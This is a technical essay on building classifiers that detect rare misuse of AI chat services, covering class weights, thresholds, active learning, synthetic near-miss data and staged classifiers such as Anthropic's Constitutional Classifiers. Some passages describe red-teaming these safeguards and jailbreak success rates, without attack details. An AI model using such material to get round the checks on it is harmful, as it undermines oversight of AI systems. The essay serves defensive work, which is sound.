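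The difference is smaller for the simpler methods. An operator who knows that training gave misuse a weight of 1,000 can use the formula for undoing a weight to get a probability suitable for any new ratio. The same applies to undersampling at a known rate. Ordinary training has a much clearer advantage over AdaC2, whose effective costs depend on the number of rounds, and over SMOTE, which has no simple correction formula.

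A change in prevalence requires a similar adjustment. If misuse rises from 0.01% to 0.05% of conversations, every item's odds increase about fivefold, so an item that had a 0.1% chance of being misuse now has a 0.5% chance. The operator can multiply all the odds by five, or leave the scores alone and lower the threshold from 0.1% to 0.02%. Either way, the operator must know the new prevalence, which is hard to measure when misuse is so rare.

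Elkan's formula also assumes that only the amount of misuse has changed, as when more people send the same kinds of request. If the increase comes from a new technique for disguising requests, the existing classifier may score the new attacks below ordinary conversations, and the operator will need new training examples.

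## The case for better examples and staged classifiers

AI laboratories that build misuse classifiers mostly treat the problem as a shortage of informative examples, which class weights cannot supply. They report finding or writing examples near the boundary, where misuse and benign requests look alike, and checking doubtful traffic a second time. Anthropic has published two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers system, and neither published loss function includes a class weight.

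Adding benign examples can correct a false association that weighting the harmful class more heavily would strengthen. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's early moderation models could rate the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. A learner that relied on the phrase alone would give it an 81% probability of being hateful. Weighting hateful examples ten times as heavily would raise that to 98%. Adding 50 benign sentences that contain the phrase would instead lower it to 24%.

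### Choosing what to label

Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which items people should label next. It suits rare harm because random sampling wastes nearly all the labelling effort. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of sampled prompts, so a labeller would read about 5,900 prompts on average to find one.

In each round, they score a large random sample of traffic with the latest classifier and pick items to label in three ways. They choose some at random, so that part of the data still resembles real traffic. They choose others from items scoring above a threshold, which are likely to include real cases. The rest are items with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.

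To measure the benefit, the researchers trained one series of classifiers with this strategy and another with random sampling. Both series started from 6,000 labelled public examples. Three times, they scored 500,000 items of traffic, labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained. For five of the eight categories, the table gives the share of labelled items that fell into the category and the equivalent number in a batch of 2,000.

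| Category | Random | Active | Random, per 2,000 | Active, per 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 5 | 48 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |

Active learning improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category, and Markov and colleagues reported a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories. They measured performance by AUPRC, so a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. Reweighting could not have replaced the extra labels, because a random batch contains less than one hateful threat on average.

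The method can miss new kinds of misuse. Selecting examples with high and middling scores finds only misuse that resembles what the classifier already partly recognises, so a new kind that scores near zero can enter the training data only through the random portion. At the running example's prevalence of 0.01%, labelling 2,000 random examples per batch would find, on average, one case of misuse of any kind every five batches.

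Active learning also distorts probabilities, much as undersampling does. About 40% of the actively chosen items were undesired in some way, against 3.4% of the random ones, so the odds were about 19 times as high. The formula that corrects for undersampling doesn't apply here, because the selection depended on the scores, and the chosen benign items are therefore unusually suspicious. An operator who needs real probabilities has to calibrate on a separate random sample.

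### A few hundred expert labels

Google Research (2025) published a more extreme version of the idea in August. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), summarises the procedure. A language model first labels a large pool of items from a short description of the task, with few or no examples. A clustering program groups similar items and finds where those labelled positive and negative overlap. Experts label only these confusing cases. The researchers fine-tune the model on the expert labels, look for new disagreements and repeat until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

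They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Raw agreement would be as misleading here as accuracy is. Two people who each mark a random 1% of items as harmful will agree on 98% of all items, and their kappa will be zero.

The process used 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds, while the baseline used about 100,000 crowd labels. A model with 3.25 billion parameters showed 55–65% higher agreement with experts when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowd labels. This gain is relative, so kappa could have risen from 0.2 to 0.32 or from 0.5 to 0.8. The experiment reduced the number of labels 220-fold to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems.

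The new labels came from experts and also covered harder cases, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing boundary examples and how much from having fewer wrong labels. The method also depends heavily on the first model. In the running example, a random sample of 450 would contain a case of misuse only about one time in 22, so nearly all the misuse that experts see must come from the automatic labelling. If the first model confidently classifies a type of misuse as benign, and nothing similar has a positive label, experts will not see it.

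### Writing the near misses

When traffic doesn't contain enough boundary cases, developers can write them. OpenAI's early hate classifier reacted to the names of groups, so Markov and colleagues filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object. The sentence is hateful if the subject is a group but harmless if it is an object. To label both versions correctly, a classifier has to learn that the insult and the group matter only in combination.

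They trained classifiers on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled items from production traffic. AUPRC on production traffic changed as follows:

| Category | Public data | With synthetic | With production data too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
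| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples clearly improved the ranking for hateful content, but they barely helped for self-harm and worsened the ranking for graphic violence. Real traffic helped in every category and accounted for nearly all the improvement for self-harm. In another test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt without checking it, which made the classifier worse. They suspect that unchecked examples help mainly when a developer has almost no labels.

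### Training data from written rules

A developer who wants to block help with chemical or biological weapons may be in exactly that position, with few real cases to label. The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from written rules instead:

1. Developers write a "constitution", which lists restricted and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, the example is that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
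2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for the categories on both lists. A second step removes any refusals that it wrote by accident.
3. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the texts while keeping their meaning. A language model also writes new attempts to get past safeguards.
4. The developers fine-tune two language models on the results, together with a pool of harmless material. One model checks the user's input. The other reads the answer as it appears and can stop it at any word.

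Sharma and colleagues found that leaving out the list of permitted content made the classifiers less robust, and that refining it reduced false positives. For the chemical-weapons classifier, the list covers household chemicals, school chemistry and dozens of similar topics. It also contains odd entries, such as developing release systems for a computer program and increasing concentration when working. These reuse words from the restricted list, which covers release systems for weapons and concentrating chemical agents. Like OpenAI's templates, they give the classifier benign examples that share words with the harmful ones.

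Examples near the boundary are useful only if their labels are right, and poor attack examples can make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that automatically written attacks produce harmful answers, and that supposedly benign queries aren't so close to the boundary that they add noise.

### A threshold set on benign traffic

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds without choosing a cost ratio. They tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test set while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and be at most 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, it could rise by at most 5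 percentage points.

This procedure suits rare misuse because benign conversations are plentiful and the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. It still implies a cost ratio, but nobody has to state one. It maximises recall on attacks the developers assembled, which may differ from those real users attempt.

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the resulting system refused 19 more than the same model without classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. At that rate, there would be 3,800 additional refusals in the million conversations of the running example. Even if these included all 100 cases of misuse, precision would be below 3%. The increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions, so the average understates the burden on people who ask them. On automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of attacks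 that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

An earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic. For the improved version, the developers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training texts in more ways, switched to a smaller model and reset the thresholds. When they applied the new method to the prototype's rules, refusals fell to about 1.74% and fewer attacks succeeded. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced refusals, but it would have let more attacks through. The comparison somewhat favours the new version, because the attacks came from people who had been trying to break the old one.

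Sharma and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, varying the training data while holding the false-positive rate fixed. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks, and those trained on more kinds of variation generally did too. Because the false-positive rate didn't change, the improvement must come from better ranking.

### Escalating instead of refusing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Its classifiers read the answer together with the request, instead of judging each separately. It also works in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic, but it cannot refuse anything. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to refuse.

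In a one-month trial on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final flag rate was 0.05%. Anthropic has not published how many real cases of misuse passed each stage, so the misuse column below is invented, as is the second stage's rate of false alarms. They show how such a system could work on a million conversations:

| | Benign | Misuse |
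| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 999,900 | 100 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 55,000 | 98 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 440 | 93 |

If the first stage refused everything it flagged, it would block 55,000 benign conversations, and fewer than one refusal in 500 would be correct. Reducing those false alarms to 440 with the first stage alone would take a threshold strict enough to remove more than 99% of them, and a weak classifier would probably lose much of the misuse as well. With a second stage, each first-stage false alarm adds only a little computation, so the developers can set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all misuse. As in the Viola-Jones cascade, the two stages' false-positive rates multiply (here 5.5% × 0.8% = 0.044%), and so do their recalls.

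The 0.8% is harder to achieve than it looks, because the benign conversations that reach the second stage are the most suspicious ones. If both classifiers made the same mistakes, the second check would remove few false alarms.

A pure cascade flags nothing that its second stage would not have flagged if it had checked all the traffic. The main advantage of the first stage is therefore its effect on cost, which for each exchange is

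c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic escalated. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade whose first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produces internally as it writes. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. With c₁ close to zero and e at 5.5%, compute falls to 0.055, one-eighth of what the first cascade used. The paper reports that the total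 is roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

The final system decides escalated cases by a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so it is not quite a pure cascade. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

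Other companies stage their checks differently. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a fast classifier that looks for biological or cybersecurity topics and a reasoning model that examines the conversations it finds. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so this first stage may miss less, but it also escalates biology students' harmless questions. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) uses simple filters to select candidate advertisements, then groups similar ones. A language model reviews one advertisement from each group, and its decision applies to the rest.

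### Weighting tokens within a conversation

The probe's training reweights tokens rather than classes. The probe must give a score after every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, an ordinary loss treats that paragraph as harmful in one case and benign in the other, which pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout it.

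Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. They average the scores over a window of 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. Then they weight each position by a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If zₜ is the averaged score at position t, its weight is

wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. A small τ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a large one spreads it evenly. They set τ to 1. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the logistic losses at each position.

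For an exchange with four positions and scores of −4, −4, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001, 0.047 and 0.951. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 2.19 | 0.09 |
| Benign | 0.94 | 2.93 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked correctly, because it gave a high score where the harm appeared, but equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low scores at the start. If the exchange is benign, the high score at the end would have wrongly stopped the answer, and the softmax weights triple the penalty for that mistake.

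The weights add up to 1 in every exchange, so this scheme doesn't give misuse exchanges more total weight than benign ones. It also doesn't adjust for prevalence. If the probe misses a harmful exchange completely, most of the weight still goes to the passage it scored highest, and training raises that passage's score.

The researchers trained probes with both changes, with either one, and with neither. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract dangerous information. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change helped by itself, and the combination worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. The combination also beat the loss function from the first generation. Because all the probes refused the same share of WildChat, this is good evidence that weighting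 tokens improved detection itself, at least on attacks of this kind.

### What the flag rate leaves out

A flag rate of 0.05% means the false-positive rate can hardly exceed 0.05%, but it gives no information about recall. A program that flagged 500 in every million conversations at random would have the same flag rate. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused.

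Anthropic also calls the new rate an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The older figure came from a small sample and a classifier with different rules. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design with newer rules and compared it with its successors:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-generation design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
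| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's largest advantage is its lower cost. In this comparison, it refuses about a third less often than the first-generation design and slightly more often than the two systems in between.

The third column is the closest substitute for recall. It comes from red-teaming, in which Anthropic pays people to attack the system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it extracts answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single event. If the system were as easy to break as the first-generation design, it would still do at least this well by chance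 about 15% of the time. Red-teamers are also more persistent than ordinary misusers, and for the later systems Anthropic gave them sample questions and the criteria for grading answers.

OpenAI has published something closer to a recall figure. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company turned on its biological safeguards for that product as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reports 84% for its misuse monitor on one test set, according to the LessWrong post *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*. This is presumably the share of dangerous cases caught, since the neighbouring figures, 88% and 97% on two other sets, are the shares of inputs for which the model's own training averted bad outputs. If the two defences failed independently, at most about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both. Their failures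 are probably correlated, because a user skilled enough to get around one may also get around the other.

Any such percentage depends on how hard the test is. On OpenAI's older set of requests about violent wrongdoing, ChatGPT agent avoided unsafe answers every time. On a newer set, built to be harder and to resemble real conversations, it did so 93.3% of the time. Recall that is 84% on difficult cases could therefore be higher on everyday misuse. Precision is also hard to judge from that figure without a false-positive rate on real traffic.

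Recall can fall after release because adversaries adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a first-generation system to the public for a week without updating it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a method that worked across all the questions. In normal operation, the developers would have responded to such attacks as they appeared. Sharma and colleagues consider adaptability a strength of written rules. When they noticed weaknesses during development, they could change the rules and generate new training examples without collecting data by hand.

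## Does reweighting improve detection or only move the threshold?

Giving the rare class more weight nearly always raises recall at the default threshold of 0.5, but so does lowering the threshold of an unweighted model. Weighting improves detection only if the weighted model catches more misuse than the unweighted model at the same number of false alarms. Many published comparisons omit this test.

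### Matching the false alarms

Suppose an operator trains two ideal classifiers on the running example of a million conversations, one without class weights and one with a weight of 99 on each misuse conversation. The counts below are hypothetical, but the thresholds follow from the formula for undoing a weight.

| Training | Threshold | Misuse flagged (of 100) | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
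| Plain | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Weighted | 0.5 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Plain | 0.01 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Weighted | 0.99 | 20 | 10 |

The plain classifier at a threshold of 0.01 flags exactly the same conversations as the weighted classifier at 0.5, so the weight only moved the threshold. A paper that reported only the first two rows would make the weight look successful, because at 0.5 the weighted classifier finds three times as much misuse as the plain one. If the weight had improved detection, the weighted classifier would find more cases at the same number of false alarms, for example 70 instead of 60 at 1,400.

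A fair test sets each classifier's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then compares recall. Comparing precision at the same recall works equally well, because higher precision then means fewer false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers every threshold, which avoids having to choose one but also counts thresholds that no operator would use.

ROC AUC doesn't depend on the threshold either, but it is too coarse for rare misuse. Two classifiers whose curves differ only at false-positive rates below 1% can differ by at most 0.01 in ROC AUC. In the running example, a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms.

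The studies below mostly report F1 (also called the F-value), which depends on the threshold. With several classes, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores. Reweighting can raise either score just by moving a badly placed threshold.

### When a weight can change the ranking

In theory, a flexible model with ample data gains nothing from reweighting because it ranks items correctly without it, but a very limited model can gain a lot. For example, a classifier that can test for only one keyword might have to choose between two. The first appears in 90 of the 100 misuse conversations and in 5,000 benign ones, while the second appears in 30 misuse conversations and 20 benign ones.

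Plain training chooses the second keyword, which makes 90 errors against 5,010 for the first. With a weight of 1,000 on misuse, the weighted errors are 70,020 for the second keyword and 15,000 for the first, so training chooses the first. This improves detection for an operator who can accept 5,000 false alarms. With that many false alarms, the first keyword finds 90 cases of misuse, while the second finds only about 30 because the conversations without it all have the same score and can't be ranked. A larger model could use both keywords and would need only the right threshold.

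Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested whether this difference between weak and strong learners appears in practice. They trained seven kinds of learner on 73 tabular data sets and balanced the classes by copying rare examples, using SMOTE, or using one of three SMOTE variants. They repeated each run seven times with different data splits. The table gives averages over the data sets, using the best of the five balancing methods for each learner and measure.

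| Learner | F1 at 0.5, plain | F1 at 0.5, balanced | F1 with tuned threshold, plain | ROC AUC, plain | ROC AUC, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 | 0.673 | 0.804 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.483 | not possible | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.497 | 0.482 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
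| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.514 | 0.504 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

At the default threshold, balancing helped every learner. For XGBoost and CatBoost, another library for gradient-boosted trees, tuning the threshold of the model trained without balancing helped just as much and needed no retraining. The ROC AUC columns show that balancing also improved ranking for the weaker learners, but not for CatBoost. Balancing the data raised ROC AUC by 0.014 for AdaBoost, less than the 0.052 gained by replacing AdaBoost with CatBoost trained without balancing.

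With CatBoost, SMOTE lowered the logistic loss on rare items by 19% and raised it on common items by 44%, but the ranking hardly changed. A simple shift in the scores would produce the same pattern.

The study also helps explain why earlier papers were more favourable to SMOTE. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor chose the settings that did best on the test data, as researchers had in some of those papers, every version of SMOTE appeared to help even the strongest learners. When they chose settings on separate validation data, that advantage disappeared for XGBoost and CatBoost.

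*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) objects that ROC AUC is the wrong measure for imbalanced data. It also points out that the main F1 comparison tunes the threshold only for the plain models, and argues that oversampling still improves LightGBM and XGBoost when every model's threshold is tuned. The objection to ROC AUC is serious for misuse detection, where only very low false-positive rates are usable, because balancing could help or hurt at those rates without visibly changing the ROC AUC.

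### Weights that fade during training

Most text classifiers are neural networks, which are often large enough to fit every training example. Weighting can then lose its effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weight strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the effect had almost vanished.

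On average, 82% of the networks trained with different weights agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weight, which removes some of the randomness.

The effect fades because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training item correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its scores more extreme. For a correctly classified item, a weight of 256 has about the same effect on the loss as reducing the item's margin by log 256, or 5.5. That is a large change to a margin of 6 but a negligible one to a margin of 200. Eventually, the boundary depends on where the closest items lie and hardly at all on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formalized this in *Understanding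 the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Developers rarely train long enough for the effect of weighting to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also preserved some of the effect. Unlike weighting, removing examples of one class still changed the predictions after long training.

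Byrd and Lipton found that a weight may not even move the threshold, which is a different problem from moving it without improving detection. They measured how many items the networks assigned to each class, not how well the scores ranked the items.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined the early stage of training, when weights do have an effect. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without reweighting, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40 and the common digits from the rare ones by step 150. It began to separate the two rare digits only around step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all these distinctions together, and by step 70 it was about equally good at each.

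A simplified mathematical model explains why plain training learns to tell common classes apart before rare ones. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, plain training takes about √R times as long to learn the difference between two rare classes as between two common ones. That is about three times as long when R is 10 and 100 times when R is 10,000. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove the delay. With enough training, weighted and plain training reach the same result.

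Reweighting can therefore improve detection when training stops early, because moving the threshold cannot supply a distinction the network has not learned. Longer training might achieve the same thing. The theory applies less directly to a detector with only two classes, misuse and benign, because the simplified model has only one distinction to learn and so no learning order to correct. It fits a classifier with separate labels for malware, fraud and threats better.

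### Weights when only the last layer is trained

Developers often leave a pretrained network unchanged and train only its last layer, a linear classifier that uses the features the network computes. This layer may be too small to fit every example, so weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that gives both classes the same error rate. If π is the share of rare examples and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight is

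w = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second grows as data become scarcer. When 20% of examples belong to the rare class and there is one feature for every five examples, the ratio is 4 but the formula gives 7.

If δ is at least 2π, no weight can make the error rates equal. This means that a weight can equalize them only if the classifier has fewer features than twice the number of rare examples. With 100 misuse conversations, the limit is 200 features, and many language models compute thousands. The practical limit may be less strict, because many features carry almost no information. In the image data that Stromberg and colleagues used, two or three combinations of features accounted for 99% of the variation.

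Equal error rates are not the same as better detection, and the paper's formulas can be used to compare the two at matched false alarms. In its synthetic example, 20% of items are rare, and the class averages are four standard deviations apart:

| Training | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of 7 | default | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Plain | default | 90.6% | 1.7% |
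| Plain | lowered | 96.8% | 5.5% |

The weight seems to improve recall by about four points at the default threshold, but it lowers recall by more than two points when the weighted and unweighted classifiers have the same false-positive rate. The weight makes the classifier depend more on the few rare examples, and therefore on their random peculiarities. This calculation assumes two bell-shaped classes with the same spread and a squared-error loss, which favours plain training. Real features could give a different result.

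Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on photographs. With only 20 examples for retraining, the larger weight gave a lower error on the worse-recognised class than the ratio of class sizes did. They used a fixed threshold and did not compare the two weights at the same false-alarm rate.

### How many examples the rare class has

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Dong and Zhong, 2026) benchmarks plain training against five losses for rare classes. Dong and Zhong fine-tuned three pretrained models to identify cell types from gene activity, using three data sets and three random seeds, for a total of 162 training runs. They treated a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data, and used the average AUPRC over rare types to measure how well the scores ranked cells of those types above others.

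| Loss | Change from plain training | AUPRC on rare types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | none | 0.712 |
| Weighted | weights inversely proportional to class size | 0.728 |
| Class-balanced | weights that level off for large classes | 0.734 |
| Focal | less weight on items the model finds easy | 0.719 |
| LDAM | wider margins for rarer classes | 0.690 |
| Logit adjustment | scores offset by class frequency during training | 0.700 |

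The best loss improved AUPRC by 0.022, but results for any one loss had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10 across models and seeds, so the improvement is small and uncertain. LDAM ranked second on macro-F1 but last on AUPRC. Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types but had the lowest precision, and Dong and Zhong conclude that it mainly moves the threshold.

They then looked for what predicts how much each rare cell type benefits. The gain in F1 from the best loss shrank as the number of training examples grew. Over 19 cell types, the gain had a correlation of −0.77 with the logarithm of that number. The correlation weakened to −0.53 when they included four more types that models recognised poorly with every loss. The number of examples predicted the benefit better than the type's share of the data did.

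The measure of gain somewhat exaggerates this pattern. It is the highest of the six F1 scores, including the plain one, minus the plain score. It therefore cannot be negative, and chance inflates it most where scores vary most, usually in types with few examples. Some decline would appear even if all six losses were equally good. F1 also mixes changes in ranking with changes in threshold.

Misuse detection differs from cell classification because people can disguise misuse to evade a classifier, and because misuse is far less common than most of the rare cell types were. But many developers build misuse detectors the same way, by fine-tuning a pretrained network on a few examples of an important class. The lesson most likely to carry over is that the absolute number of examples matters more than prevalence. At 0.01% prevalence, a provider with 100,000 misuse examples should expect little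 benefit from reweighting, while one with 100 might gain something. There is also a lower limit, since none of the losses reliably recognised the two cell types that had only three training examples each.

### Focal loss

Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, reweights items by difficulty instead of class. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (2026), a study of automatic language grading, gives the formula as

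−(1 − p)^γ × log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary logistic loss, and larger values reduce the weight of items that the model already classifies confidently.

Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% for every benign conversation in the running example, and 10% for every misuse conversation. Under the ordinary loss, the benign conversations contribute about 1,000 and the misuse conversations 230, so 81% of the loss comes from conversations the model already classifies correctly. With γ set to 2, the benign total falls to 0.001, while the misuse total falls only to 187.

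Focal loss keeps most of the weight on a benign request that closely resembles misuse, because the request is difficult to classify. A class weight would make that request less important relative to all misuse. Focal loss could improve how such requests are ranked, but the evidence for this is thin. In Dong and Zhong's benchmark, it raised AUPRC by only 0.007. *ECG for laboratory values* (2026) used heart recordings to predict which of four ranges a blood marker fell into. Class weights raised the average ROC AUC from 0.714 to 0.726, with overlapping confidence intervals, and focal loss combined with weights gave 0.709.

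A more favourable result comes from *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025), which compared focal loss with class weights for finding security flaws in code. Averaged over 30 runs, focal loss had a recall of 72.8% and an F1 score of 61.2%, against 66.1% and 48.2% for class weights. These figures imply a precision of roughly 53% against 38%, so the focal version found more flaws and raised fewer false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot do. However, the comparison had no unweighted model, and the focal figures are for the best of five settings. The researchers still chose class weights for their final system because focal loss was sensitive to its settings and could be unstable.

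Developers also use focal loss on harmful text without testing its effect separately. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) combines it with class weights to find anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. The study compares human labels with labels from a language model, so it does not measure what focal loss contributed.

### Tests on harmful text and network attacks

In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) compared weighted and plain training of logistic regression on 24,783 tweets, of which 1,430 were hateful, 19,190 offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 neither. They averaged the results over five splits of the data.

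| | Plain | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on hateful tweets | 26.6% | 48.5% |
| Precision on hateful tweets | 54.7% | 40.9% |
| Offensive tweets labelled hateful | 1.5% | 5.0% |

This comparison tests the weighted and plain models at different false-alarm rates. If the measured rates held across the whole collection, weighting would find about 310 more hateful tweets and wrongly label about 690 more tweets as hateful, so only about 31% of the extra flags would be correct. Lowering the plain model's threshold would also add flags less reliable than the first ones, so these figures do not show whether weighting improved the ranking.

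In Alve and colleagues' second dataset, hateful posts were not the smallest class, and the same weighting rule lowered the F1 score for hateful posts from 75.7 to 73.7 while raising the score for offensive posts. Weights based on class size favour rare classes, whether or not they are the most harmful.

Class weighting does not reliably make the default threshold of 0.5 the best one. *Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) gave rare labels up to 48 times the normal weight. Tuning the thresholds after training still raised macro-F1 by 0.87 to 5.98 points over the default. Both results come from the same weighted model, so the comparison cannot show whether the weights improved the ranking.

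The closest published test to AI-service traffic is *TWGuard*, in which Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, to prompts from Taiwan. They compared training on a natural mix, in which 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, with training on a balanced mix. When the classifiers were matched on recall, the natural mix gave higher precision at most levels, so the classifier trained on balanced data would raise more false alarms there for the same number of detections.

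Only part of the data is real service traffic. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 48 came from users of an experimental chatbot and 621 from a public forum. A language model wrote the other 633 by turning safe prompts into unsafe ones, and people then checked them. Chu and colleagues took the benign examples from texts that automatic filters had scored as low in toxicity, so the data probably contain too few of the harmless texts that look unsafe and cause false alarms in practice. Unsafe prompts make up 7.18% of the data, about 700 times the prevalence in the running example.

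Attacks are similarly rare in network intrusion detection. *ST-GAT* (Parkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to train the same neural network on simulated company traffic. The third method in the table, prototypes, classifies an item by its distance from the average example of each class.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class weights | 96.65% | 99.14% |
| Prototypes | 95.43% | 98.96% |
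| Balanced sampling | 94.37% | 97.99% |

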